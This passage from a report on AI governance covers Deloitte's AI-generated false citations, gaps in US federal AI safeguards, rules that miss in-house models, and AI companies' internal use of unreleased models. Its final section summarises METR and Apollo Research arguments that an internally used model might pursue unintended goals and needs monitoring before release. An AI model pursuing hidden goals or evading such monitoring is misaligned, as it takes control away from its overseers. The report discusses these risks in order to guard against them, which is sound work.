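Deloitte also told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the cause. Tania Rishniw, deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, disputed this on 8 September, writing that Deloitte had never attributed the errors to AI when it apologised. She asked Deloitte to correct the record and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the roughly A$440,000 fee. Deloitte agreed to repay the instalment. Its chief executive apologised in October, when Deloitte (2025) accepted that staff had not followed proper review and oversight processes.

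The corrected report appeared on 3 October and disclosed the use of AI. But in its covering letter, Deloitte listed only one AI use as an addition to the report, which was the agreed tool for analysing code. The letter did not mention the tools that had produced the false citations. Such a disclosure is accurate but leaves out what a reader most needs to know.

Deloitte's corrections were also doubtful. In its first reply, it proposed replacing six citations to an invented book with citations to the same real chapter, without page numbers, although the originals had cited several different pages. Rudge noticed that the reissued report sometimes replaced one false reference with several new ones. NDTV's *Deloitte To Repay Australian Government After AI Errors Found In Official Report* quotes his view that this suggested the original claims were not based on any particular source. When a reference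 turns out to be false, the author should first check whether any evidence supports the sentence, and delete it if none does. Adding another reference that seems to fit can make an unsupported claim look better supported than before.

Deloitte maintained that none of the changes affected its findings. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations nevertheless replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page.

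### What changed in contracts

The Australian government planned new contract clauses to keep consultants fully responsible for their work, whether or not they use generative AI, and to require them to be transparent about using it, according to the Oberon Review. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that officials also told senators in December that the finance department was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers. In Canada, Newfoundland and Labrador changed its contract templates ten days after the press revealed false citations in a C$1.6 million Deloitte report, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*.

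A clause on responsibility settles who pays for an error but does not help anyone find it, so a client should also ask for a list of the tasks the supplier used AI for, and for the logs if a dispute arises.

Disclosing the use of AI did not prevent the next failure. In October 2026 outsiders found errors in a Deloitte report for Western Australia on merging three universities, and the state government ordered changes (Times Higher Education, *Revise and resubmit*, 2026). The report disclosed that Deloitte had used generative AI for research, summaries and proofreading. It still contained false references, and in one scenario it gave the total of A$514 million and A$145 million in costs as A$399 million instead of A$659 million, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*. It isn't clear that AI caused the wrong totals, but checking the addition could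 have caught them.

The state asked for its A$166,000 back. It then suspended Deloitte from most government work for three months, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. The suspension was a much harsher penalty than the partial refund in the federal case.

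## How often safeguards are missing, and why

The grants office has tested neither of its tools, and nobody independent has reviewed them. It is hard to say how unusual this is, because most organisations don't publish which safeguards they lack. American federal agencies come closest, since every year they list their uses of AI and, for the riskier ones, say which required safeguards are in place. The agencies write these entries themselves and leave many gaps, which are also informative.

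### What the federal inventory shows

GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* says federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI. They classed 445 of these as high-impact, which broadly means that the output is a principal basis for a decision about people's rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of the high-impact uses. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to report, so the list omits much of the most sensitive analysis.

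Even the basic counts differ by source. GovExec reports 56 agencies and 105% growth in disclosed AI uses since 2024, while Brookings reports 41 agencies and 69% growth. Part of the growth reflects better reporting rather than more use. NASA's list went from 18 uses to 425 mostly because it began to include research, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

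Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about how the agency limits the risks. A use falls in that group if even one item is missing, and Brookings counted an item as missing if the agency described it as "in process" when the tool was already in use. That is fair, since an unfinished impact assessment doesn't protect anyone. But a tool that lacks only a finished appeal process counts the same as one with nothing in place, so the figure doesn't mean that 85% of these tools ran without safeguards.

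### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices for high-impact uses or stop using the tools. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when its reporters asked 28 agencies how they had complied:

| Response | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Said the work was complete | Labor; Veterans Affairs, which filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed uses |
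| Left part of it unfinished | NASA (monitoring and independent review); State (no appeal process recorded); Environmental Protection Agency |
| Reclassified uses as not high-impact | Energy (two uses); Environmental Protection Agency (one) |
| Retired uses or moved them back to pre-deployment | Veterans Affairs (four uses); State (one) |
| Waived a requirement | Energy (independent review of one tool) |
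| Published an inventory without risk levels | General Services Administration |
| Published no update | Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation |

The deadline had some effect. Labor says it paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Moving a tool back to "pre-deployment" is also a proper response if staff stop relying on it, but an inventory can't show whether they have.

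Two of the agencies that published nothing have the tools that can do the most harm. One is Homeland Security, which uses the Mobile Fortify app to identify people from photographs during law enforcement operations. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, but it had known about the deadline for a year.

The entries from Veterans Affairs also show that the 85% figure should be given with a date. These 90 uses are about 20% of all 445 high-impact uses, deployed or not, so if their entries had been complete when Brookings counted, at most 80% of uses could have been missing something. Either Brookings counted older entries and the share has since fallen, or some of the department's fields are marked "in process".

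FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the FBI had 139 approved AI uses, compared with the 50 it listed in January. The FBI had completed none of the requirements for the nine deployed high-impact uses on the January list, and the Justice Department had still not published an update. The FBI says the additional uses will appear in the next annual inventory.

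### Missing records and missing safeguards

An empty field may mean that an agency skipped a safeguard, or that it applied the safeguard without recording it. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) probably found some of each when it examined five deployed high-impact uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). These uses help the IRS select its workload, a job much like that of the grants office's scoring model. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026), two had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments done under older guidance. Four had no record of data-quality testing, although staff said they had checked the data and found it fit for use.

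They may well have done so, but without a record, nobody else can tell what they checked or whether they checked again after the data changed. Care was particularly important because the models draw on a data warehouse that, according to its web page, should not be relied on in place of the source systems for operational decisions.

The FBI's chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, says that a review board tests each use in various environments. That is hard to reconcile with nine uses that had met none of the requirements, unless the board's tests differ from the required ones or nobody entered the results.

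Staff need only an afternoon to write up a check they have already done, but a proper test of the grants office's language model takes weeks. A manager should therefore ask staff for the data they used, the date and the result. If they can't produce these, the office should repeat the check.

A complete record can also mislead, because an entry for human oversight looks the same whether reviewers catch 90% of errors or 10%.

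Some safeguards are missing because no rule clearly asks for them. The Government Accountability Office compared the Office of Management and Budget's AI guidance with ten privacy challenges that its experts identified. The guidance gave direction on two of them (staff skills and expanding the use of AI with privacy protections) but did not fully address the other eight. An agency could therefore follow the guidance and still leave personal data exposed.

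### Reclassification and waivers

The easiest way for an agency to comply is to decide that a use isn't high-impact. In the 2025 inventory, agencies made that decision for 110 uses that fall into a category presumed to be high-impact. If all 110 belonged in the high-impact group, the group would total 555, and agencies would have exempted one in five from the required practices.

Brookings also matched entries from 2024 and 2025. Of the 207 uses that agencies flagged in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept an equivalent label in 2025 and 32 lost it. The 32 include nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which help to triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half the cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Eight other uses gained the label in 2025.

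Some of this relabelling is sensible. One of the two uses that Energy reclassified was Copilot for Microsoft 365, a general office assistant. If staff only use it to edit emails, testing it like a tool that decides people's benefits would waste a reviewer's time.

Officials apply the same test differently. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact. Within Homeland Security, the immigration enforcement agency removed the high-impact label when an output was not the principal basis for a decision, while the border agency kept it for uses where the output was not the "sole" basis.

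Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. The grants office could answer that question for both tools without a meeting. But it would cover many more uses, including some trivial ones, so it suits a first sorting better than a final ranking.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, has moved in the opposite direction. In August, OPM told agencies that four uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact if an authorised official independently reviews the output, according to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* (2026). The four uses are drafting job descriptions, helping to evaluate applicants, checking files for completeness before an offer, and analysing past hiring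 in aggregate. OPM's chief information officer said agencies had too often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact.

He has a point about job descriptions, but screening applicants is different. Suppose 300 people apply for a post and a tool recommends 20. If the official reads all 300 applications, as OPM's condition seems to require, the tool saves little time. If the official reads only the 20, nobody has independently reviewed the other 280, and the tool has in effect rejected them. Removing the high-impact label also removes the required testing that could reveal this.

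Waivers were rare in April. The Energy Department's was for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it presumably didn't need a waiver. Homeland Security has since made waivers much easier to grant. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised directive, in effect since September, lets Homeland Security's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on particular uses. The officer has to document the reasons and comply with the law and government-wide policy.

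That limit should preserve the federal minimum practices for high-impact uses, but not the department's own additional rules. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that the waiver needs no independent review or notice to Congress and has no expiry date. An expiry date would be easy to add. The White House set a one-year limit in June when it let national security agencies make exceptions to an order to cancel certain AI companies' contracts, and it required a report on each exception within 30 days.

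### Testing the explanations

The civilian agencies had been working on practices similar to those now required since March 2024, two years before the deadline, but the instructions from their own departments came late. A common explanation for missing safeguards, that organisations adopt AI faster than anyone can write rules for it, therefore fits these agencies poorly. The IRS began using AI to classify tax returns in 2017 and issued its policy for meeting the federal rules in February 2026. In July, three months after the deadline, its research division said it was still waiting for guidance from the Treasury.

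Security rules seem to be behind. In October 2026, the acting head of the council of federal information security chiefs described a working group on governing AI security that the council had only recently set up, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*.

In some agencies, no one is clearly responsible for AI safeguards. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April. In September its inspector general said the agency needed to set up an AI governance board and classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). A report of no high-impact uses is unreliable if no one is responsible for checking it. But the FBI has both a chief AI officer and a review board, so assigning responsibility isn't enough.

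Reviewers are also scarce. Brookings counted 318 federal job listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time roles requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and March 2026. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department called human review untenable. This is especially worrying because agencies rely on human review when they declare a use not high-impact. Workload can't be the whole explanation, though, because Veterans Affairs filled in the fields for 90 uses while NASA had not finished them for one.

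The inventory doesn't measure how often staff use unapproved tools, because agencies can list only the tools they know about. Even the FBI's undisclosed uses had been approved. Agencies have at least given staff less reason to use unapproved tools. An official at the Office of Management and Budget said that in 2025 more than three-quarters of the largest agencies deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

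Staff can still use an approved chatbot for an unapproved purpose, such as deciding a benefits claim, and the agency's records may list the chatbot only as a general office assistant.

The evidence for weak enforcement is stronger than for any of these explanations. Under the federal rules, the agency that wants to use a non-compliant tool is also responsible for switching it off. The IRS agreed to complete its missing impact assessments by November, seven months late, and apparently kept the models running. The Department of Labor, under the same rule, says it stopped its non-compliant uses. The rule seems to work where an agency's managers choose to follow it.

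Their choice may depend on who does the work and who benefits. If the grants office's language model saves 23 minutes a case, as the Home Office's summary tool did, it saves caseworkers about 1,121 hours a year on 2,925 summaries. Preparing the two test sets takes 300 hours, so testing is well worth the time for the office as a whole. But the caseworkers' manager gets the benefit of the time saved, while someone outside the analysts' team has to organise the test and take the blame for any delay. Claimants suffer most of the harm if the test is skipped. There is little direct evidence that this explains the federal gaps, although the IRS research division admitted that it had not made data-quality procedures a priority before using data in high-impact models.

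### The case for lighter rules and NSPM-11

Safeguards can also keep a useful tool from people who need it if approval is slow. Brookings's list of obstacles to federal AI includes a risk-averse culture and security approvals designed for software that rarely changes. Nearly 60% of the AI uses for which it had deployment information were still pilots or at an earlier stage. An agency that spends months assessing a harmless drafting tool also has less time to assess one that selects people for investigation.

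President Trump applied this argument to national security in NSPM-11, the memorandum he signed on 5 June 2026 to replace President Biden's NSM-25. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the earlier policy burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dependent on single vendors.

NSPM-11 orders national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". They had 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly bring in models from several vendors.

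The memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Within the same 120 days, officials had to submit standard methods for testing models and develop baseline security practices. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system they depend on without the government's approval. That rule would help with one of the grants office's problems, which is that a vendor changes the model after the office has tested it.

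Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for the lawful use of AI. The memorandum bars AI from unlawful surveillance, censorship and embedding ideological bias, but it does not list minimum practices like those civilian agencies must follow. It leaves those to a governance policy, due within 90 days, which should match the civilian rules where appropriate.

Supporters see this as a workable combination. *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco's statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomes the updated military policies and the plans to expand technical talent. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum requires speed and safeguards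 together. He adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and he wants Congress to put the main elements into law and fund independent evaluation.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments on automation bias, sees more continuity with NSM-25 than change, but he questions whether this administration will carry out the parts about accountability.

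The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is more critical. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that a framework published with NSM-25 banned certain uses, identified high-impact ones and set minimum practices, and that NSPM-11 doesn't replace it. EPIC is right about the text. "Reliable" and "controllable" are goals, and an analyst's manager can't tell from them whether a tool needs an impact assessment. The governance policy could fill the gap, but repealing the old rules before issuing new ones leaves agencies to decide for themselves in the meantime.

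The governance policy and the revised directive on autonomous weapons were due on 3 September, when the 90 days ended. Neither seems to be public, though agencies may have issued documents internally, and the memorandum also provides for a classified annex.

The Pentagon introduced rules for AI-assisted software development on 8 September, apparently as a separate project. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and that a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security. Developers may not enter non-public information into generative AI tools unless the tools run on the department's own systems and have its approval. They must also record the models and versions they use. These rules are more specific than anything in NSPM-11, but they cover how software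 is written, not the intelligence reports analysts produce with it.

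## Why models built in-house escape review

When the grants office bought its language model, purchasing staff, lawyers and the IT security team all had a chance to object. Nobody had to approve the scoring model before the office began using it to select which claims caseworkers read. The office's own analysts built it and ran it on one of its servers, so there was no purchase to review.

Some rules cover the models an organisation buys but not the ones it builds. Others cover in-house models fully, and a few are less strict with bought tools than with in-house ones.

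### Checks that begin with a purchase

A buyer usually sends a supplier a questionnaire asking how it tested the product, where it stores data and who can read it. The buyer can then write the answers into the contract as duties, such as deleting data after a month or giving notice before changing the model. If the supplier refuses, the buyer can decline to buy. With an in-house model, nobody has to fill in the questionnaire, and the office can't threaten to withhold payment from its own analysts.

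American federal agencies have one memorandum on using AI and another, M-25-22, on buying it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI acquisitions by agencies, counting anything an agency used a contract to pay for, including help with development or testing. A model that an agency's own staff built without contracted help falls outside both M-25-22 and the audit.

Purchase checks can also be weaker than they seem. The GAO found that four large agencies did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, such as which contract terms on testing had worked. The vendor's answers also don't cover connections that the buyer adds later, as happened with the grants office's language model.

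Cloud authorisation works similarly. FedRAMP, the American government's programme for assessing the security of cloud services, lets agencies rely on one assessment instead of each doing its own. The White House's 2024 memorandum on the programme excludes systems that only one agency uses and that aren't offered as a shared service. So if an agency builds a fraud model on a rented cloud platform, FedRAMP covers the platform but usually not the model. The agency must still authorise the system under its general security rules. Neither process is designed to show whether the model flags the right people.

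### Laws that begin with a sale

Product law mostly protects customers from sellers, so it may not cover a product that nobody sells. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers some software, including programs that help doctors diagnose patients. A company that sells such a program usually needs an outside body to assess it first. Article 5(5) exempts a hospital from most of the regulation for devices it makes itself and uses only in-house.

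To qualify for the exemption, the hospital must still meet the regulation's basic safety and performance requirements, run a quality system, and learn from experience in clinical use. It must also justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs equally well, and publish a declaration about the device. It can't pass the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.

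There is a good reason to let models built in-house skip a full outside review. A hospital that treats a rare disease may need software that no company would find worth selling, and the review could cost more than the software. But without it, doctors can rely on a diagnostic model that nobody outside the hospital has examined.

The EU's AI Act closes much of this gap for the uses it calls high-risk. The definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3* include supplying a system "for own use" as a way of putting it into service. They also allow a public authority to be a provider, the Act's term for the party with most of the duties. A grants office in the EU that built a high-risk benefits tool would therefore have the duties of both developer and user, even if it never sold a copy.

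The Act also covers some adapted tools. If an organisation changes the intended purpose of a general assistant so that the assistant becomes high-risk, Article 25 makes that organisation the provider. The grants office couldn't then refer every question about its claim summaries to the vendor.

### Research and pilots that drift into use

Most rules allow experiments, because nobody could build a model that had to pass its final tests on the first day. Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, contains two research exemptions. One covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes on sale or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions.

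If the grants office's analysts run their score on last year's closed claims, that is ordinary testing. Once caseworkers open files because of the score, the office is using it for its intended purpose, and I don't think calling it a prototype should change anything.

The Act ends the exemption when a system goes into service, but an in-house builder could easily misread the rule. *Scope and objectives*, a question-and-answer page from the European Commission, describes the exemption as covering work before a system "is released on the market". An analyst whose model will never be on the market might conclude that the exemption lasts forever.

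M-25-21, the US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum on agencies' use of AI, excludes basic and applied research, but not research whose purpose is to develop a particular application for an agency. The grants office's fraud score would never have qualified for that exclusion.

Pilots get more room. An agency can run one without the minimum practices for high-impact AI if it meets four conditions:

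- the pilot is limited in scale and duration
- the chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally
- people who may interact with the AI can opt in or out where possible, with enough notice to decide
- the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable

The memorandum sets no maximum number of people or months for a pilot. Suppose the grants office tries its score on 2,000 claims for three months. The caseworkers like it, so the manager extends the trial to the summer and then to a second region. A year later the pilot covers all 50,000 claims, and the office has removed the opt-out because claimants suspected of fraud would use it. The pilot no longer meets the conditions, but someone has to notice and report this.

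Some models never even have a pilot. An analyst writes a formula to decide which files to read first, a colleague asks for a copy, and the team leader starts sending the results round every Monday. Eventually the IT department puts the formula into the caseworkers' software. Each step is small, and none is an obvious time to ask whether the model is ready. When an organisation buys a tool, signing the contract at least gives someone an occasion to ask.

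Old models can also fall outside new laws. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applied to high-risk systems already in use only if their design later changed significantly, but systems for public authorities had to comply by August 2030 regardless.

### Definitions, builders and secrecy

SR 26-2, the American bank regulators' guidance, excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets". The exclusion applies to both bought and in-house tools, but it mostly benefits in-house work because spreadsheets are usually made in-house. Staff may also read it too broadly. It covers only simple arithmetic, so a statistical fraud score is still a model even if an analyst builds it in Excel.

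The guidance's exclusion of generative AI affects bought tools at least as much as models built in-house. M-25-21's definition of an AI system favours buyers, because it leaves out common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

In-house models are also harder to review independently. If three analysts at the grants office wrote the scoring model, the manager will probably ask one of them whether it works. That analyst may answer honestly and still miss an error, because they will test the cases they thought of when they wrote it. Someone who buys a product at least works for a different employer than the builder and has some reason to be suspicious.

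Rules differ in how far they prevent this. M-25-21 requires a reviewer from inside the agency who had no part in development, but that reviewer could still be a close colleague of the developers. The AI Act lets providers assess their own compliance for most of its listed high-risk uses, including public benefits. This also applies to systems for sale, but a customer may ask the seller for more evidence, and an in-house model has no outside customer to do so.

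Secrecy makes it harder still to find a reviewer. A fraud team has good reason to hide its scoring factors from claimants, who might change their answers to get a lower score. But if the team hides them from everyone else in the office, nobody else can ask whether the factors are fair. Agencies keep some details of bought tools secret too. *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, a register drawn from the 2025 federal inventory, lists the vendor only as "Law Enforcement Sensitive" for four facial-recognition uses by the immigration enforcement agency.

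### What each rule covers

| Rule | What triggers it | Is an in-house model caught? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Putting a system on the market or into service, including for own use | Yes, with the main duties falling on high-risk uses. Scientific research and testing before use are exempt, but real-world testing is not covered by the second exemption |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Selling a medical device or putting it into service | Only partly, if a hospital makes it and uses it in-house under the conditions of Article 5(5) |
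| M-25-21 | A federal agency developing, using or acquiring AI | Yes. Certified pilots are exempt from the high-impact practices; national security systems are outside the memorandum |
| M-25-22 | A federal agency buying AI | No, unless the agency pays a contractor for part of it |
| FedRAMP | A federal agency using a cloud service | Usually not, if only one agency uses it. The cloud platform underneath is caught |
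| SR 26-2 | A bank using a model that fits the definition | Yes, though the guidance isn't binding and leaves out generative AI, agents, simple arithmetic and fixed rules without underlying theory |
| Directive 505 | An American intelligence agency developing, acquiring or using AI | Yes. The main exemptions are for free public tools and for trials before a purchase |

Rules triggered by the use of a model tend to cover models built in-house, while those triggered by a transaction tend not to. Four of the seven rules do not exempt in-house models.

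Some of those four are stricter on in-house models. Directive 505 exempts free public chatbots, and it also exempts tests of a vendor's product, as long as the agency is deciding whether to buy it and doesn't use it in its operations. It has no matching exemption for testing a model the agency has built. When an agency trains a model or has one trained for it, the directive also requires the training data to be synthetic or lawfully obtained and used. That requirement doesn't mention models the agency acquires already trained.

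Bought models can also be harder to review well because, as the Federal Reserve warns, the vendor may withhold code or data. M-25-21 allows an agency without access to the source code, model or data to test the tool by sending it queries, or to give test data to the vendor, which then runs the test on its own product and returns the results. The grants office could examine all the code in its own scoring model, but it would need to find someone other than the analysts to do it.

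### Hospitals that build their own models

The best evidence on how organisations check models in practice comes from American hospitals, which use them to predict, for example, which patients will get worse. In *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on data from their own health system and 44% had done so for bias, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025).

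Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate their models for accuracy and bias, the opposite of what we would expect if in-house models escaped review. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reports that the same was true of hospitals with high operating margins and those in a larger health system. In *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, McDill (2025) quotes Nong's explanation that better-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and evaluate them in-house, while poorer ones buy products off the shelf.

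I would be careful with this result. Building and testing a model require the same statisticians, so a hospital that can build one can probably test it too. A poor hospital that started building models wouldn't gain anyone to check them by doing so. A later survey, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), found that hospitals in a larger system were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to develop their own predictive models, after allowing for other characteristics.

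The published comparison is also between hospitals, not models. A hospital that built one model and bought nine could report evaluating most of its models without having evaluated the one it built. The survey doesn't establish that the evaluators were independent of the builders, either. Nong and colleagues suggested that self-developed models might need more attention because federal regulation did not cover them at the time.

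The 44% figure for bias also sounds worse than it is. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models for bias in 2023, and a further 29% had evaluated some or a few. By 2024, the share evaluating all or most of their models had risen to 57% for bias and 71% for accuracy. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and only about half of those surveyed responded.

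"Self-developed" probably means something different for language models. In 2025, 55% of hospitals with predictive AI and 29% of those with generative AI said they had developed some of it themselves. Richwine and colleagues think most of this involved modifying commercial models, such as by writing better instructions for them. The grants office's language model would fit that description. Evidence that hospitals test their own statistical models is weak evidence that anyone tests a bought model after a colleague has rewritten its instructions.

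### No federal comparison of built and bought

In the American federal inventory, agencies report whether they bought or developed each tool and which safeguards are in place. Comparing the two groups ought to settle the question, but I know of no published comparison, and the current data would support only a poor one.

The register of vendor names shows why models built in-house escape review, since a list of tools with named vendors will naturally contain few of them. Agencies named a vendor for only 115 of the 445 high-impact uses. They described 75 of these as purchased, 35 as a mixture of contracting and in-house work, and one as purely in-house, with four not stated. The one in-house entry is an environmental monitoring pilot that lists its vendor as "Python", a programming language. The register rightly does not treat the other 330 uses as built in-house.

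Agencies don't apply the categories consistently either. The border agency lists the face-recognition app Mobile Fortify as purchased from a vendor. The immigration enforcement agency lists the same app as a mix of contracted and in-house work, and explains that it gets the technology through the border agency.

Even with complete entries, a simple comparison of purchased and in-house tools could mislead. If agencies buy tools for police work and build their own for research, a difference in safeguards might reflect the type of work rather than who made the tool. A fair comparison would match tools with similar uses inside the same agency.

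### JPMorgan's risk model

In 2012 traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office in London lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out depending on whether borrowers default. The bank limited such bets partly through "value at risk", an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a few trading days in a hundred. That January the office's figure pushed the whole bank over its limit.

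A specialist inside the office built its new value-at-risk model. He had never built one before, according to the bank's own task force, which reported in January 2013. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to another by hand. When the office adopted the model at the end of January 2012, the office's estimated risk fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, a US Senate investigation later found.

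Part of the fall came from a mistake in a formula. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every movement looked half as large as it was. If a rate rose from 100 to 120, for example, the spreadsheet calculated 20 ÷ 220, or 9.1%, instead of 20 ÷ 110, or 18.2%.

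The bank's model review group did review this model, and SR 11-7, the regulators' earlier guidance on model risk, had been out for nine months. The reviewers noticed that copying data by hand was prone to error, but they approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process. Nobody checked whether it had. The task force also found that the reviewers had required only limited testing against past results.

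The traders' bets caused the losses, and a correct risk figure might not have stopped them. But the low figure removed a warning while the office was still adding to its positions. The people who wanted a lower figure worked in the same office that supplied the model. This conflict of interest would have been less direct if the model had been bought.

The bank went back to the old model in May 2012 and corrected the office's average risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. In January 2013 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency found the bank's model risk management inadequate and ordered the bank to improve it. Later that year JPMorgan agreed to pay about $1 billion in penalties to American and British regulators over the affair.

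### The Dutch childcare benefit scores

The Dutch tax authority did much more harm, to people who had no way of knowing that a model was involved. It pays a childcare allowance, and from 2013 it used its own risk-classification model to select applications for checking. The model learned from past cases which features were associated with incorrect claims. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that, from March 2016 to October 2018, one of the features the model used was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

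An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* says that the official got no information about why the model had scored an application highly. Someone who knows only that the model flagged a file as suspicious is likely to keep looking until they find a fault, such as a missing signature.

The tax authority often reclaimed a family's whole allowance over a small mistake such as a missing signature, which could mean repaying tens of thousands of euros. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, some of whom lost their homes. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

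The model was only one of the causes. The full-repayment rule came from the law and how officials and courts applied it, and some of the worst fraud investigations started from tips and suspicions about particular childcare agencies. I have not seen an estimate of how many families suffered because of the score alone.

Data protection law applied to the tax authority whether it built the model or bought it, so, as with JPMorgan, an exemption for in-house models does not explain what happened. The regulator fined the authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, more than three years after the model stopped using citizenship. The fine also covered older failures. The authority should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in January 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for about 1.4 million people.

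The government offered victims at least €30,000 each in compensation. It also opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022, and the data protection authority set up a unit to coordinate their supervision the following month. Agencies had no legal duty to enter their models when the register opened, so it depended on them to do so voluntarily. DUO was still using its student profile then, and stopped in 2023 after journalists reported on it.

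## AI companies' use of their own unreleased models

Internal deployment means an AI company's use of its own model inside the company, often before any release. For example, the vendor that sold the grants office its language model may have a newer one that no customer can use yet, and the vendor's engineers may already rely on it to write software, run experiments and produce training data for the next product. As with the grants office's scoring model, no purchase prompts anyone to review it. But the scoring model's mistakes affect one office's claimants, while faults in a model that helps to build other models can affect everyone who later uses those models.

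Models in internal use also tend to have fewer restrictions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that AI companies often give researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A company may also let the model read private code, change experimental code or start training runs. Outsiders have little chance to notice problems, because customers, researchers and journalists can examine a released product but not a model that only staff can use.

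### The case for checks before release

Many AI companies built their safety policies around tests before public release. In January 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, argued that such tests come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares them with crash tests for cars, which work because a car mostly endangers people after someone buys it. A powerful AI model could do harm earlier if a thief stole it, an employee secretly misused it, or the model itself pursued goals that nobody intended. The company can reduce the last two risks by switching the model off, but the risk of theft remains for as long as the model's file exists.

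METR wanted companies to forecast what their next models could do, and to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also called for tighter security around model files, monitoring of internal use, published policies and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

Three months later, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report, that the leading AI company may have an incentive to keep its best model away from competitors, possibly for the model's whole working life. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that can do some of their work is very valuable to its owner. It speeds up work on the next model, which helps the company pull further ahead. If the model were never released, a test required before release would never take place.

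That remains a prediction, since the large developers still sell their leading models. Stix and colleagues also acknowledge that there was no public evidence on how carefully companies checked the models they used internally, so their 2025 argument rested mainly on incentives and comparisons with other industries.

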